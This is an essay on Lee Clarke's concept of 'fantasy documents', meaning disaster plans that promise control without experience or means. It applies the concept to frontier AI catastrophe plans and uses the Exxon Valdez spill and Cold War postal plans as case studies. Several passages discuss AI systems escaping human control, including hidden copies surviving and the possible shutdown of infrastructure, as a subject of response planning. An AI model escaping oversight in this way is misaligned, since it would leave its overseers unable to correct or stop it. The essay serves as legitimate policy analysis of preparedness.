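# Fantasy documents in disaster planning and the credibility of AI catastrophe response plans

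## Disaster plans and the AI catastrophes they are meant to cover

A contingency plan sets out who will do what if a particular emergency happens. Airports, hospitals, oil companies and governments keep such plans, mostly for emergencies that somebody has handled before. In 1999 the sociologist Lee Clarke gave the name "fantasy documents" to plans in which an organization promises to control a disaster that it has neither the experience nor the means to manage. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and some governments, now publish plans for emergencies that AI might cause. No AI disaster has yet reached the scale of the worst ones these plans cover.

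An airport emergency plan is an example of an ordinary disaster plan. The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Airport emergency plan* lists what an American airport with airline service must include. The plan gives instructions for nine kinds of emergency, including aircraft accidents, bomb incidents and fires at fuel stores. It gives the name, location, telephone number and emergency capability of each hospital that has agreed to help, with similar details for ambulance services and rescue squads. It also lists the vehicles that will carry the injured and the dead, and the buildings that will take them in. As far as practicable, it must provide medical care for the number of people on the largest airliner the airport can expect to serve. The operator must review the plan every year with everybody who has a part in it, and airports that take large scheduled airliners must also hold a full-scale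 exercise at least every three years.

On 19 July 1989 the rescue services of Sioux City, Iowa, had to use their disaster plan. United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people aboard, had lost the hydraulic pressure that works its controls, and the crew were trying to reach the city's airport. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sioux City Had Its Emergency Rescue Teams at Ready* that local services had rehearsed almost exactly this problem in 1987 and had drilled again two weeks before the crash. They also had about 45 minutes' warning, which is unusual, and some 35 fire engines, ambulances and police cars were waiting when the aircraft arrived.

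The plane broke up and burned. According to *Disaster Planning Pays Off at Sioux City Air Crash* (Hildreth, 1989), the area's annual drills and a good plan for traffic and security helped rescuers find, treat and move all of the roughly 40 critically injured people within 45 minutes of the impact. However, the truck that should have refilled the fire engines could not pump water, and crews needed about two hours to bring the fire under control. More than 180 people survived, but it is hard to say how many of them the plan saved, since the crew's flying and the long warning also helped.

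### The four jobs of a response

Responding to any emergency involves detecting the event, deciding what to do about it, containing it and recovering from it. At Sioux City, officials learned of the emergency from the pilots' radio call. They then decided to open a command centre, block off traffic and call in off-duty staff before anyone knew whether the aircraft would reach the runway. Fire and ambulance crews contained the harm, and the hospitals began the recovery.

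Specialists divide incident management into slightly different stages. For computer security incidents, NIST, the US standards agency, uses preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a final review. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses a similar sequence for AI but adds a verification step between detection and response, so that someone establishes that the alarm is real before ordering anything drastic.

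Deciding whether to respond, which includes verification, is easy to neglect because it needs no equipment. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined what would happen if an AI system escaped human oversight and found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. An organization with excellent containment tools can still fail if nobody knows who may order a response or on what evidence.

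### Planning for what has hardly ever happened

Insurers and safety engineers usually use probabilistic thinking, which starts from how likely an event is. Possibilistic thinking starts from how bad the event could be. Clarke wants planners to do more possibilistic thinking, and he illustrates the two kinds with air travel in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*. Passengers board because they know that crashes are extremely rare, but they also know what happens if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and both thoughts are reasonable. Similarly, people buy life insurance without expecting to die that day. Clarke's *Worst Cases* (2005) argues at book length for asking questions such as what would happen if the power grid went down for six months.

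Clarke does not reject probability, but he argues in *Possibilistic thinking* (2008) that large disasters are too few to form a meaningful distribution, so planners cannot use one to estimate the chance of the next. A record without disasters also proves little. After *n* years without a given disaster, the highest yearly chance *p* still compatible with the record (at 95% confidence) solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. That is nearly one in ten after thirty years and about one in two after four. The real chance may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out one that high. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant from year to year, a poor assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI does.

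For someone writing a response plan, the lack of practice is a bigger problem than the lack of data on how often an event occurs. Fire crews at Sioux City had earlier crashes to learn from, and an exercise could reproduce much of what they would face. A planner for an unprecedented event has to guess what it will look like, which tools will work and how people will behave, and cannot correct those guesses until it happens. Possibilistic thinking gives a good reason to plan for such an event, but it does not provide the ability to carry out the plan.

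Rare disasters can still be well understood, however. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he calls Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, an easy worst case, because engineers already had the means to keep the water out and researchers could tell in advance how many residents would not leave and what help they would need. Officials failed despite having this knowledge. The relevant experience available for any extreme event is therefore worth assessing, and for AI it varies a good deal from one kind of catastrophe to the next.

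### Frontier developers and the catastrophes they plan for

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a first company tried it that September, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such policies, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. Most of the policies set thresholds. A company decides in advance that a certain ability would be dangerous, for instance the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If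 a model has that ability, the company adds protections, such as tighter security against theft of the model and limits on what users can get out of it. Eight of the twelve policies also contain conditions under which the company would halt development.

The law now requires some of this planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the rules in several jurisdictions in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the European Union, companies can show that they meet binding obligations by signing a voluntary code of practice, which includes a framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with both sets of rules in mind.

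These rules and policies treat an AI catastrophe as mass casualties or very large damage caused by the misuse of an AI system or by the system's own actions. Zhang and colleagues set the lower limit at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, roughly the scale of a major natural disaster. The three recurring kinds are a pandemic or chemical attack planned with AI help, an AI-driven cyberattack on essential services, and loss of control over AI. All three appear in the EU code, California's law and OpenAI's framework, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, groups much the same dangers together. The EU code and OpenAI's framework also cover harmful manipulation of people, which would probably build up over time, with no obvious moment to raise an alarm.

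Companies already treat the first kind as a real possibility. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence produced with advisers from over 30 countries, notes that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The response to a released pathogen would depend little on whether a model had helped someone make it. Health authorities would have to notice unusual illness early, identify the agent, and slow its spread until vaccines or treatments could be made and distributed. A chemical attack would leave far less time to clear the area and to decontaminate and treat the people in it. Much of this work is familiar. Clarke argued two decades ago that people have been through influenza pandemics before and know how to reduce the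 deaths, though he also predicted that governments would not prepare. An engineered pathogen, however, might behave unlike any natural one.

In a cyberattack on electricity, water or hospitals, defenders would have to find the intrusion, cut off the affected systems without doing more damage than the attacker, keep the service going by other means, and repair the same flaw wherever else it exists. Operators have experience of all this against human attackers, but AI could increase the speed of an attack and the number of targets hit at once. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a level its policy reserves for new kinds of threat with "no ready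 precedent". This matters for response as well as prevention, because defenders have not practised against a threat without precedent.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Bengio and colleagues limit the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Responders would have to locate the computers running the system, cut it off from other machines, and make sure that no hidden copy survives before they reconnect anything. Gruetzemacher stresses the last step, since reconnecting too early would undo the earlier ones. In his scheme, the mildest incidents need only measures inside a single data centre. The worst call for shutting down power supplies and other critical infrastructure, which he expects would affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water.

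Planners have the least experience with loss of control, and the remedy might itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher also argues that if loss of control is strictly defined as irreversible, a response plan has no purpose, and the only useful work is done beforehand, by making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over. A plan that promised to regain control in such a case would therefore be empty, however well written.

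### Prevention and response

Prevention means stopping an event from starting, and response means acting once it has started. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with fire: building codes keep fires from breaking out, and fire escapes limit the losses when one does. They focus on prevention. China's emergency law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and warn the public, then rescue people and limit the damage, and finally rebuild. Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety frameworks fit the first two phases.

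METR's comparison of the twelve published policies identifies nine common elements, including thresholds, testing, security, conditions for halting and outside oversight. None is a procedure for a disaster already under way. Individual companies do write about incidents, so their plans need to be examined separately. Gruetzemacher similarly finds that almost all research on loss of control is about preventing it.

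The imbalance is defensible, because effort is better spent on prevention when a response would come too late or cost as much as the disaster. A developer that concentrates on testing its models may be working on the part of the problem it can do something about. But prevention sometimes fails, and the companies plan for that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that when one fails the others can still prevent harm, limit it, or alert staff in time to intervene. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

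Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, judge that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and they want draft agreements ready for states to use. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes borrowing from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. The proposal is sensible, but it leaves open how much of that experience would apply in an actual AI emergency.

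A promise about response is harder to check than a promise about prevention. A company that tests a model before release has results that outsiders can, in principle, examine. A company or ministry that claims it could contain a disaster nobody has seen before may have little to show except its plan. An airport operator can show that hospitals have agreed to take the injured, that crews know their assignments, and that it has held a full-scale exercise. What would make an organization believable when it says it could handle an engineered pandemic, an attack on the power grid, or an AI system that people cannot switch off?

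## What a fantasy document is

In July 1989 Lee Clarke spent ten days in Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez had run onto a reef four months earlier and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. He had been studying plans for nuclear war. In the public library of Valdez, the small town where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a former oil industry employee about this in an Anchorage bar and said the plans "read like fantasy documents". He recalls the conversation in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, a 2010 commentary published by the University of Chicago Press.

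Clarke's report on the trip, *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, already contains the main idea, that a contingency plan is a symbol organizations use to signal that they control situations that may be uncontrollable. He developed the idea with Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for arguing that some complex technologies are bound to have accidents, in *Prosaic Organizational Failure* (1996), an article about the evacuation plan for a nuclear power plant on Long Island. Clarke then expanded it into a book, *Mission Improbable* (1999).

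Clarke's technical name for a fantasy document is a symbolic plan. Its opposite, an operational plan, rests on relevant experience and real resources, so people can act on it. The disaster plan at Sioux City was an operational plan.

### The parts of the definition

Clarke's descriptions of fantasy documents vary slightly in wording. Together, they fit a plan when the organization behind it promises to control a disaster, has no relevant experience of doing so, and needs to persuade an audience, and when the plan would give little help to people who had to act on it.

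The promise must be definite. In his summary of the book, Clarke explains that these fantasies matter because people present them as promises they can keep. An organization that admitted a limit, such as that rescuers could do nothing for people close to a nuclear explosion, would not be producing a fantasy on that point. Clarke thinks society would be safer if organizations made more such admissions.

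Relevant experience is harder to define. Clarke explained in a 1989 report that organizations prepare for the unknown by drawing on routines they developed for recurring problems. Those routines may not suit a large disaster, and experience with similar problems is not enough if earlier responses went badly. The oil industry's plan for Alaska drew on cleanups of smaller spills, and most of those cleanups had failed.

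Organizations use fantasy documents to convince an audience that a dangerous system is safe and that experts are in charge. The audience may be a regulator who can refuse a licence, a court, a legislature, or the people who live near a plant. However, nearly every emergency plan reassures somebody. An airport's plan can comfort passengers and still work, so reassuring an audience does not by itself make a plan a fantasy document.

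Finally, responders cannot use the document because, according to Clarke, its writers have substituted wishful thinking for expertise and history. A long and precise plan can still be useless if, for example, it lists the right telephone numbers but nobody who answers is able to do the job.

### From uncertainty to acceptable risk

Mauro Guillén (2001), who reviewed *Mission Improbable* for Administrative Science Quarterly, thought its main contribution was perhaps to show how fantasy documents help organizations turn uncertainty into risk that people will accept. Risk here means a danger with known odds, such as losing at roulette, while uncertainty means that nobody knows the odds.

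An electricity company that runs a nuclear plant often has to repair power lines after storms, so it knows roughly what damage to expect and how to fix it. It knows much less about serious reactor accidents, which are rare. Its managers treat the accident as if it resembled a storm, a claimed likeness that Clarke calls an apparent affinity, and experts fill in the plan with procedures that worked after storms. The regulator receives a document with assignments and timetables, much like any other emergency plan. The regulator can then ask whether the remaining danger is acceptable, although nobody has learned anything about reactor accidents from writing the plan.

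A simple calculation, which is not Clarke's, shows how much an estimate of risk can depend on the response plan. Suppose a disaster has a yearly chance *p* and would cause damage *L* if nobody responded, and the response prevents a share *e* of that damage. The expected yearly damage is *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*). If a company says its response would prevent 90% of the damage and a regulator accepts this, the regulator's estimate is a tenth of *pL*. If the response would really prevent only 10%, the expected damage is nine times that estimate. The value of *e* comes from past results when the emergency is familiar, but it may come from the plan itself when the emergency is unprecedented, and the calculation doesn't show which source was used.

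Talk of coordination makes the promise sound more solid. Clarke noted in 1989 that the Alaskan plans assumed flawless communication and full agreement among agencies about what to do. US Department of Energy scenarios for accidents and terrorist attacks involving spent nuclear fuel in transit apparently made the same assumption, whereas planners for accidents inside nuclear plants had come to allow for confusion. An accident Clarke mentions shows why planners should. In 1984 a truck spilled a load of US Navy torpedoes near Denver during rush hour, where several freeways meet, and the city took nine hours to find out how to deal with them.

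A plan can also describe coordination instead of explaining how the work would be done. A planner who cannot say how anyone would decontaminate a city can still draw a correct chart of which agency would lead the work and whom it would notify. Coordination mattered a great deal at Sioux City, but the ambulance crews and hospitals there could do the jobs the plan gave them. Clarke disagreed with people who thought more organization would have saved the response in Alaska, because the plans in force already told more than a dozen organizations what to do.

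### Who produces fantasy documents

In Guillén's reading of the book, fantasy documents come out of conflicts among company managers, regulators, local governments, courts, consulting firms, protest groups and the press, and elites alone do not orchestrate them. Clarke's 1989 report supports this. State regulators insisted that the Alaskan plan cover a very large spill, the oil companies' consortium objected, and the state then approved the two pages that the consortium wrote. Clarke found greed an insufficient explanation because industry was not the only party that had accepted the plan.

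A requirement to plan can help create a fantasy document. A company that needs an approved plan to operate cannot easily say that nothing would work, and the official who would then have to refuse the licence may not want to hear it. Opponents who attack the plan at hearings may push the company to add detail, but the extra detail does not make anyone better able to respond to a disaster.

Clarke's later language is harsher. In the University of Chicago Press commentary, written while a BP well was still leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, he accused governments and oil companies of a huge charade and blamed the people who create fantastical response plans. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a manager who signs an empty plan under pressure still bears some responsibility for it. But they suggest different remedies. Punishing a few dishonest executives might be enough if they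 are the cause, but if regulators and courts reward confident plans, the next executives will write them too.

Diane Vaughan, who wrote a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, endorsed the book's account of the gap between plans and the ability to carry them out. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, reviewed it for the Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management, according to Clarke's website. Guillén suggested defining the fantasy document as a "cultural artifact" as well as a tool of persuasion, because a plan may shape an organization's daily decisions even if no disaster happens.

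### Mail after a nuclear war

One of Clarke's cases is the US Postal Service's plan to deliver mail after a nuclear war. The agency's own history, *The Postal Service's Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War*, describes much of the planning. In 1952 President Truman ordered every federal agency to plan how it would keep up its essential work in an emergency. In 1955 the Post Office told the heads of its facilities to choose successors in case an emergency incapacitated them or cut them off. In 1959 every post office received a carton of emergency change-of-address cards and a carton of cards that displaced people could use to tell their families they were safe. Postal workers took part in national drills, and by 1962 about 1,500 of them belonged to an amateur radio network that would carry messages if normal lines failed.

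The plan drew wide attention in 1982, when officials had to defend a new version in Congress. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (2)* (1982) described a 16-chapter manual that covered recalling retired letter carriers and screening packages for radioactivity. FreightWaves' *Postal News Daily Report June 8, 2017* (2017), looking back on the press coverage, mentions a 300-page plan. If bombs destroyed Washington, management would pass to Memphis and then to San Bruno, California, according to a caption by the artist Mariona Barkus in *Nuclear Mail* (1982).

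Ralph Jusell, the Postal Service's civil defence coordinator, told a House hearing, "Those that are left will get their mail." Time's *Americana* reported that the service would temporarily suspend express and registered mail but deliver first-class letters even if survivors had run out of stamps. Members of Congress asked who would be able to write letters or pay bills. Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) found that planners had also recorded a radio message telling survivors how emergency mail could reunite separated families.

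Jusell's sentence is a clear promise. However, postal leaders conceded in the same year that the plan would be useless in an all-out nuclear exchange, according to *You'll still get taxes and mail after a nuke*, an article on the popular military website We Are The Mighty. The article is weak evidence, but if it is right, officials withdrew the promise for the worst case when pressed.

Nobody had delivered mail after a nuclear war, but parts of the task were familiar. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Postal Service used its address records to locate hundreds of thousands of displaced people, according to a report from the Postal Regulatory Commission. The change-of-address cards that officials ridiculed in 1982 were therefore a sensible idea for a disaster that leaves most of the country intact. After a general nuclear war, there might be no address to forward the mail to and nobody to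 carry it.

There is less evidence of persuasion. Much of the planning consisted of instructions for postal workers, and the politicians who examined it were unconvinced. But the manual belonged to a larger civil defence programme, which Time described as focused on evacuating likely targets and resuming normal operations after an attack. Some of its plans seemed starkly irrational to Time, such as one that expected Washington drivers with odd-numbered licence plates to wait until those with even numbers had left. Clinton St. Quarterly reported that a senator told Louis Giuffrida, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency, that Giuffrida was going to delude the country into thinking it could survive a nuclear war.

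The postal plan fits Clarke's definition fairly well for a general nuclear war, though it is somewhat unclear how far the plan was meant to persuade. If only one or two cities had been lost, much of it could have worked, because the rest of the postal network would still have existed. The same document can be symbolic for one event and operational for a smaller one, so a critic who calls a plan a fantasy needs to specify the event.

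### What the term leaves out

Clarke's planners may believe what they write, so a fantasy document is not necessarily a lie. His summary of the book describes experts who think they can evacuate huge numbers of people or clean up huge spills, and he allows that the governments and companies in the Gulf may well have believed in their own charade. He explains this partly by what he calls the disqualification heuristic, a habit of mind in organizations that filters out signs of danger and keeps signs of safety.

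Giuffrida may have been sincere too. He answered the senator by asking whether it was better to have a realistic long-term plan, while making every effort to prevent war, or no plan at all. One can think the plan was unrealistic without calling him a liar. A fantasy document may also contain lies, but an investigator would need separate evidence to prove it, such as an internal memo that contradicts the published plan.

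A bad plan leaves out something the organization could have done, such as listing a hospital or ordering hoses that fit the hydrants, and a careful reviewer could fix it. No revision could have made the postal manual work after a general nuclear war. In practice, it can be hard to tell a bad plan from a fantasy document. Clarke had to argue that the Alaska plan was one, because many people thought officials had carried out a basically sound plan badly.

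A plan can be operational even if nobody has tested it as a whole. Nobody had landed on the Moon before July 1969, but NASA had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months earlier and had trained its astronauts in simulators. Clarke counts the simulator training of airline pilots and nuclear plant operators as active contingency planning. But a drill can test the wrong thing. In 1956, a civil defence exercise in Washington used a mail van as an ambulance, with a person playing a victim on the stretcher. The exercise was a reasonable test of the van, but it didn't test whether anyone could deliver letters after a nuclear war.

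In *Disaster Response* (1989), the emergency physician Erik Auf der Heide warned of a related problem, "paper plan syndrome", the belief that writing a plan is enough to be prepared. He wanted planners to add training and resources and to start from accurate assumptions about what happens in disasters. A hospital whose staff have never read the fire plan has a paper plan, and a few weeks of practice might fix that. Practice may not fix a fantasy document, because the equipment and skills it calls for may not exist anywhere.

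In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued more generally that organizations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them, and keep those rules only loosely connected to daily work. Guillén similarly notes that, in parts of Clarke's book, daily routines seem loosely coupled to the actions a disaster would require. A fantasy document can be a ceremonial rule like these. But an organization that follows a rule for show may still be able to do the work behind it, and Clarke's term applies only when it can't.

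Thomas Birkland, who studies how public policy changes after disasters, has applied Clarke's phrase to documents that officials write afterward. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argues that many "lessons learned" reports have little to do with the real causes of a disaster and are meant to prove that somebody in authority has done something. People generally ignore them after publication because it is difficult to test whether anyone has learned anything.

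Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) gives the White House report on Hurricane Katrina as an example of an investigation that states the obvious or hides officials' mistakes. When the report was released, presidential adviser Frances Townsend said the president had demanded that officials find the lessons and learn them, according to *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006). That study looked at how emergency responders try to learn and found that the same problems persist. Birkland's main example of real learning is the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003, after which NASA began to inspect heat shields much more closely.

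Officials write such reports for much the same rhetorical reasons as they write fantasy plans. But a disaster can expose an empty response plan within hours, whereas an empty report on lessons may go unexposed for years, until a similar disaster shows that nobody acted on it.

### Judging a plan that has not yet failed

It is easy to call a plan a fantasy once it has failed. Clarke examined the Alaskan plans after the oil had reached the shore, and a sceptic could say that he was only describing failure in grander terms. The publisher's description of *Mission Improbable* makes this problem worse by saying that the plans the book studies "have no chance to succeed". Nobody can observe whether a plan would have succeeded in a disaster that has not happened.

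Most of the definition can be checked before a disaster, however. A reader can find out what an organization has promised and whether it or anyone else has done anything similar. The audience is usually identifiable too, because somebody has required, approved or challenged the plan. Only the claim that the plan could not guide action is a forecast. In 1982, members of Congress made that forecast about the postal plan for nuclear war when they asked who would be left to write letters. They were probably right, though no event has tested the forecast.

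In his 2010 commentary, Clarke proposed that a successful response to an oil spill should recover at least 20% of the oil. He said that no response on open water had ever met this standard and predicted that BP's would also fall short. The prediction, based on the record of earlier spills, was a fair test of his view of cleanup methods. His claim about BP's planning was weaker. He expected to find the pattern he had found in Alaska again and thought it highly likely that the company had assumed shallow-water methods would work at depth, but he admitted that he did not yet have definitive details.

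A plan's success or failure does not prove whether it was a fantasy. The Sioux City plan was operational even though one truck failed, and an empty plan may look adequate if the weather stays calm or the emergency is small.

Critics should therefore judge a plan by the reasons planners had for their promise when they made it. Planners had grounds for the promise if they knew of a case in which the method had worked at something like the necessary scale, or if they had tried out its main parts. If they had done neither, a critic can call the plan a fantasy before any disaster, but should withdraw the word if the organization later gains the experience or equipment it lacked. People will still disagree about how similar a past case has to be. For example, an engineer who has contained a hundred small oil spills may honestly believe that the same method would contain a large one if there were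 more boats.

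## Oil spill plans and the spills that tested them

Before 1989, the companies that shipped oil out of Alaska had plans for a large spill. Seven of them, including Exxon and BP, owned the pipeline that ends at Valdez and ran it through a joint company called Alyeska. Alyeska had accepted responsibility for the first response to any spill in Prince William Sound, which tankers cross on their way to the Gulf of Alaska. Clarke's 1989 field report compares Alyeska's promises with what it managed to do after the Exxon Valdez hit a reef there.

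### The plan for Prince William Sound

Five contingency plans covered a spill in Prince William Sound, or six counting Exxon's, which dealt mainly with cleanup. Clarke concentrated on Alyeska's because it addressed the Sound most directly. Maps and lists of equipment took up perhaps two-thirds of its 248 pages. Responders need these, but Clarke was struck by how little Alyeska had written about how a response would unfold. The company worked out only two scenarios, a spill of 4,000 barrels (168,000 gallons) and a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons). It estimated that the most likely tanker spill during the terminal's thirty-year life would be 1,000 barrels.

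Alyeska wrote the 200,000-barrel scenario at the regulators' insistence. It began by calling such a spill highly unlikely and reassuring readers that most tankers calling at Valdez were American ships with licensed masters or pilots. In the two pages that followed, it assumed waves under two feet and a five-knot wind. Ships would bring booms (floating barriers to contain oil) and skimmers (machines that collect oil from the surface) within two and a half to five hours. Within twelve hours, private boats and local aircraft would join the response, and another vessel would arrive to remove the tanker's remaining cargo.

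Alyeska also predicted where the oil from a spill of 8.4 million gallons would go. The company promised to recover 65% of it, with 50% collected at sea, including some that crews had first washed off the rocks, and 15% collected from the shore. Another 15% would evaporate, 15% would disperse naturally, and about 5%, or 10,000 barrels, would remain in the environment. Clarke could not work out how Alyeska distinguished the last three categories.

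Alyeska was more optimistic still about the 4,000-barrel spill. It expected crews to clean up 94% of the oil that reached the shore and to leave only 2.5% of the spill behind after two months. In his 2010 essay for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke wrote that the industry claimed these figures for an 8.4-million-gallon spill, but according to his own field report they were for the smaller spill.

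### What happened in March 1989

The Exxon Valdez ran aground a little after midnight on 24 March. State environmental officers were aboard within hours, and one of them told Clarke that the oil lay three or four feet deep on the water. An officer used the ship's radio-telephone to wake Alyeska's president and ask for aircraft with dispersants, chemicals that break oil into fine droplets. The president allegedly found the alarm hard to believe and went back to sleep. Alyeska was about to replace the only barge that could carry boom to the tanker. The barge's 7,000 feet of boom had been unloaded, and reloading it took ten hours.

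| | Alyeska's 200,000-barrel scenario | The Exxon Valdez spill |
|---|---|---|
| Oil lost | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Calm seas, five-knot wind | Calm at first, then 70 mph winds by the third day |
| Booms | On site within 2.5 to 5 hours | Full emergency crew arrived after at least 14 hours, and the tanker had no boom around it for another 21 |
| Dispersant | No amount or arrival time given | 4,000 gallons in stock, nearly 500,000 needed |
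| Coordination | Flawless communication and full agreement | Delay while organizations settled who was in charge |
| Outcome | 65% recovered, 5% left in the environment | Almost 1,100 miles of shoreline oiled within two weeks |

The spill was only about 30% larger than the one in Alyeska's plan, so its size explains little of the difference between the two columns. Exxon Shipping, the tanker's owner, nevertheless described the accident as "worse than our worst-case scenarios".

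Alyeska's dispersant stock suggests that it was ready only for a small spill. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Oil Budget Calculator* (2010) cites a common planning ratio of one part dispersant to twenty parts oil. At that ratio, Alyeska's 4,000 gallons would treat 80,000 gallons of oil. This is nearly twice what Alyeska expected to disperse in its 4,000-barrel scenario, but less than 1% of what the Exxon Valdez lost. This fits Clarke's view that the planners had borrowed their assumptions from small spills. In 2010 he added that these spills were on fairly closed waters, where success is possible.

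### A sound plan badly carried out?

Many people in Alaska thought the strategy had been sound and the execution poor. They pointed out that the water had been "as calm as glass" for the first two days, matching Alyeska's assumptions about the weather. They thought crews could have surrounded the oil if any organization had moved quickly, and that confusion had also delayed the dispersants. One official told Clarke the response was like a pilot losing an engine and radioing the airline's chief executive to ask what to do.

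Clarke granted some evidence for this but argued that the plans were wrong for a large spill from the start. However quickly responders had acted, they would have had less than a hundredth of the dispersant they needed. He doubted that any amount of boom could have held such a large and expanding slick, even with the best technology of the time. Then the storm made it too dangerous for boats or aircraft to work near the tanker.

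The record of earlier spills is better evidence that the plan was a fantasy document than the shortage of dispersant or Clarke's doubt about the boom. Nobody disputes the shortage, but a company can buy more dispersant, so the shortage could just mean that the plan was bad. Clarke's doubt about the boom is a judgement that nobody tested in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a 2011 report for Congress, put the average recovery rate for oil spills at about 15%. In major spills, according to the report, crews had historically recovered only a few percent of the oil, if any. Faster crews with a full stock of dispersant might well have saved some of the coast, but nothing in that record suggests that they could have recovered 65% of the oil.

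Alyeska could have given a more candid forecast. Clarke conceded that a true worst case in Prince William Sound would mean complete immobilization because the environment is so harsh. If Alyeska had admitted this in its plan, regulators would not have been reassured, but they would have learned something important about the risk they were accepting.

### Three barriers to foresight

Clarke thought that organizations in Alaska had good reasons to expect a major spill. He noted that the shipping industry could expect at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons each year, that several major spills had occurred in Alaska in the previous decade, and that oil officials had told Congress before the pipeline existed that accidents were "bound to happen". He blamed three barriers for the failure to prepare.

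One was the disqualification heuristic, the tendency to filter out signs of danger. When Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins of the Coast Guard heard about the accident, he said, "That's impossible," and added that "we have the perfect system." Alyeska had grown confident enough to cut back its spill response team in the early 1980s. Clarke suggested that twelve years without a catastrophe, since the pipeline opened in 1977, had produced a false sense of security. Such a record is weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of disaster were 22% each year, there would be a 5% chance of going twelve years without one ((1 − 0.22)^12 ≈ 0.05).

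The heuristic also tends to keep critics out of important decisions. In Clarke's example from the 1970s, the oil companies wanted to bury the entire pipeline and reconsidered only after outsiders protested that this would damage the permafrost meant to support it. By contrast, he cited research finding that air safety inspectors welcomed even inaccurate accident reports, because such reports can expose failures nobody has thought of.

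Clarke inferred the heuristic largely from what people said and did around the time of the accident, and he overstated it when he called it an institutionalized belief that major spills were impossible. Alyeska had written a scenario for one, however unwillingly. The company seems to have been closer to believing that a major spill was too unlikely to be worth much effort, which is less absurd and probably more common.

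Clarke named over-organization as another barrier. Organizations exist partly to turn decisions into routines, so they do familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. His own university could find parking for tens of thousands of people, yet getting a refund for an overpaid bill took more effort than the refund was worth. Likewise, Exxon and Alyeska were good at exploring for oil, managing it and influencing politicians, but much worse at handling a crisis.

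His best example is Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery. In its 4,000-barrel scenario, Alyeska had promised to put boom around the bay within six hours. For several days after the accident, no major organization moved to protect it or any other hatchery. Fishers from the town of Cordova and from villages asked Exxon and then the state for help, without result. They pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out.

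Clarke admitted that blaming the failure on too much organization would be an overstatement. The fishers organized too, but quickly and for a single purpose. Their success gives some support to the people who thought the response had been badly carried out, because boom did protect a bay when someone placed it in time. It does not show that boom could have held a spill of 260,000 barrels in open water.

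The third barrier, spurious consensus, arises when organizations assume that other people share their estimate of a risk and accept it. Most Alaskans did agree on developing the oil, which paid for 85% of the state government's budget. But companies and officials also assumed that the money justified any risk, that studying the pipeline had covered all the important dangers, and that everybody understood who would respond to a spill at sea. They never held a serious public debate about tanker spills, and they took the absence of protest as consent. Clarke hypothesized that opposition grows fiercer later when organizations have controlled the early discussion. Spurious consensus explains why few people demanded a better plan, though a better plan would not have made the oil any easier to recover.

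### Why greed is not enough

Realistic planning takes time and money, so companies have an obvious reason to do little of it. Clarke accepted that greed mattered in Alaska, since no oil company would have been there without the prospect of enormous profits. But government agencies had also let the system decay. The Coast Guard had reduced its ability to track ships near Valdez, and the state's environmental department, which loudly attacked Alyeska and Exxon after the spill, had approved Alyeska's plan. Its commissioner later said that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry".

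The state may have had a financial motive too, since Clarke's figures show how much of its budget came from oil. Even so, a regulator that depends on oil revenue needs a plan that looks adequate, and an oil company needs permission to operate, so both could accept the same two pages without either believing the other was greedy. Replacing Alyeska's managers with less greedy people would not have changed that arrangement.

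### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

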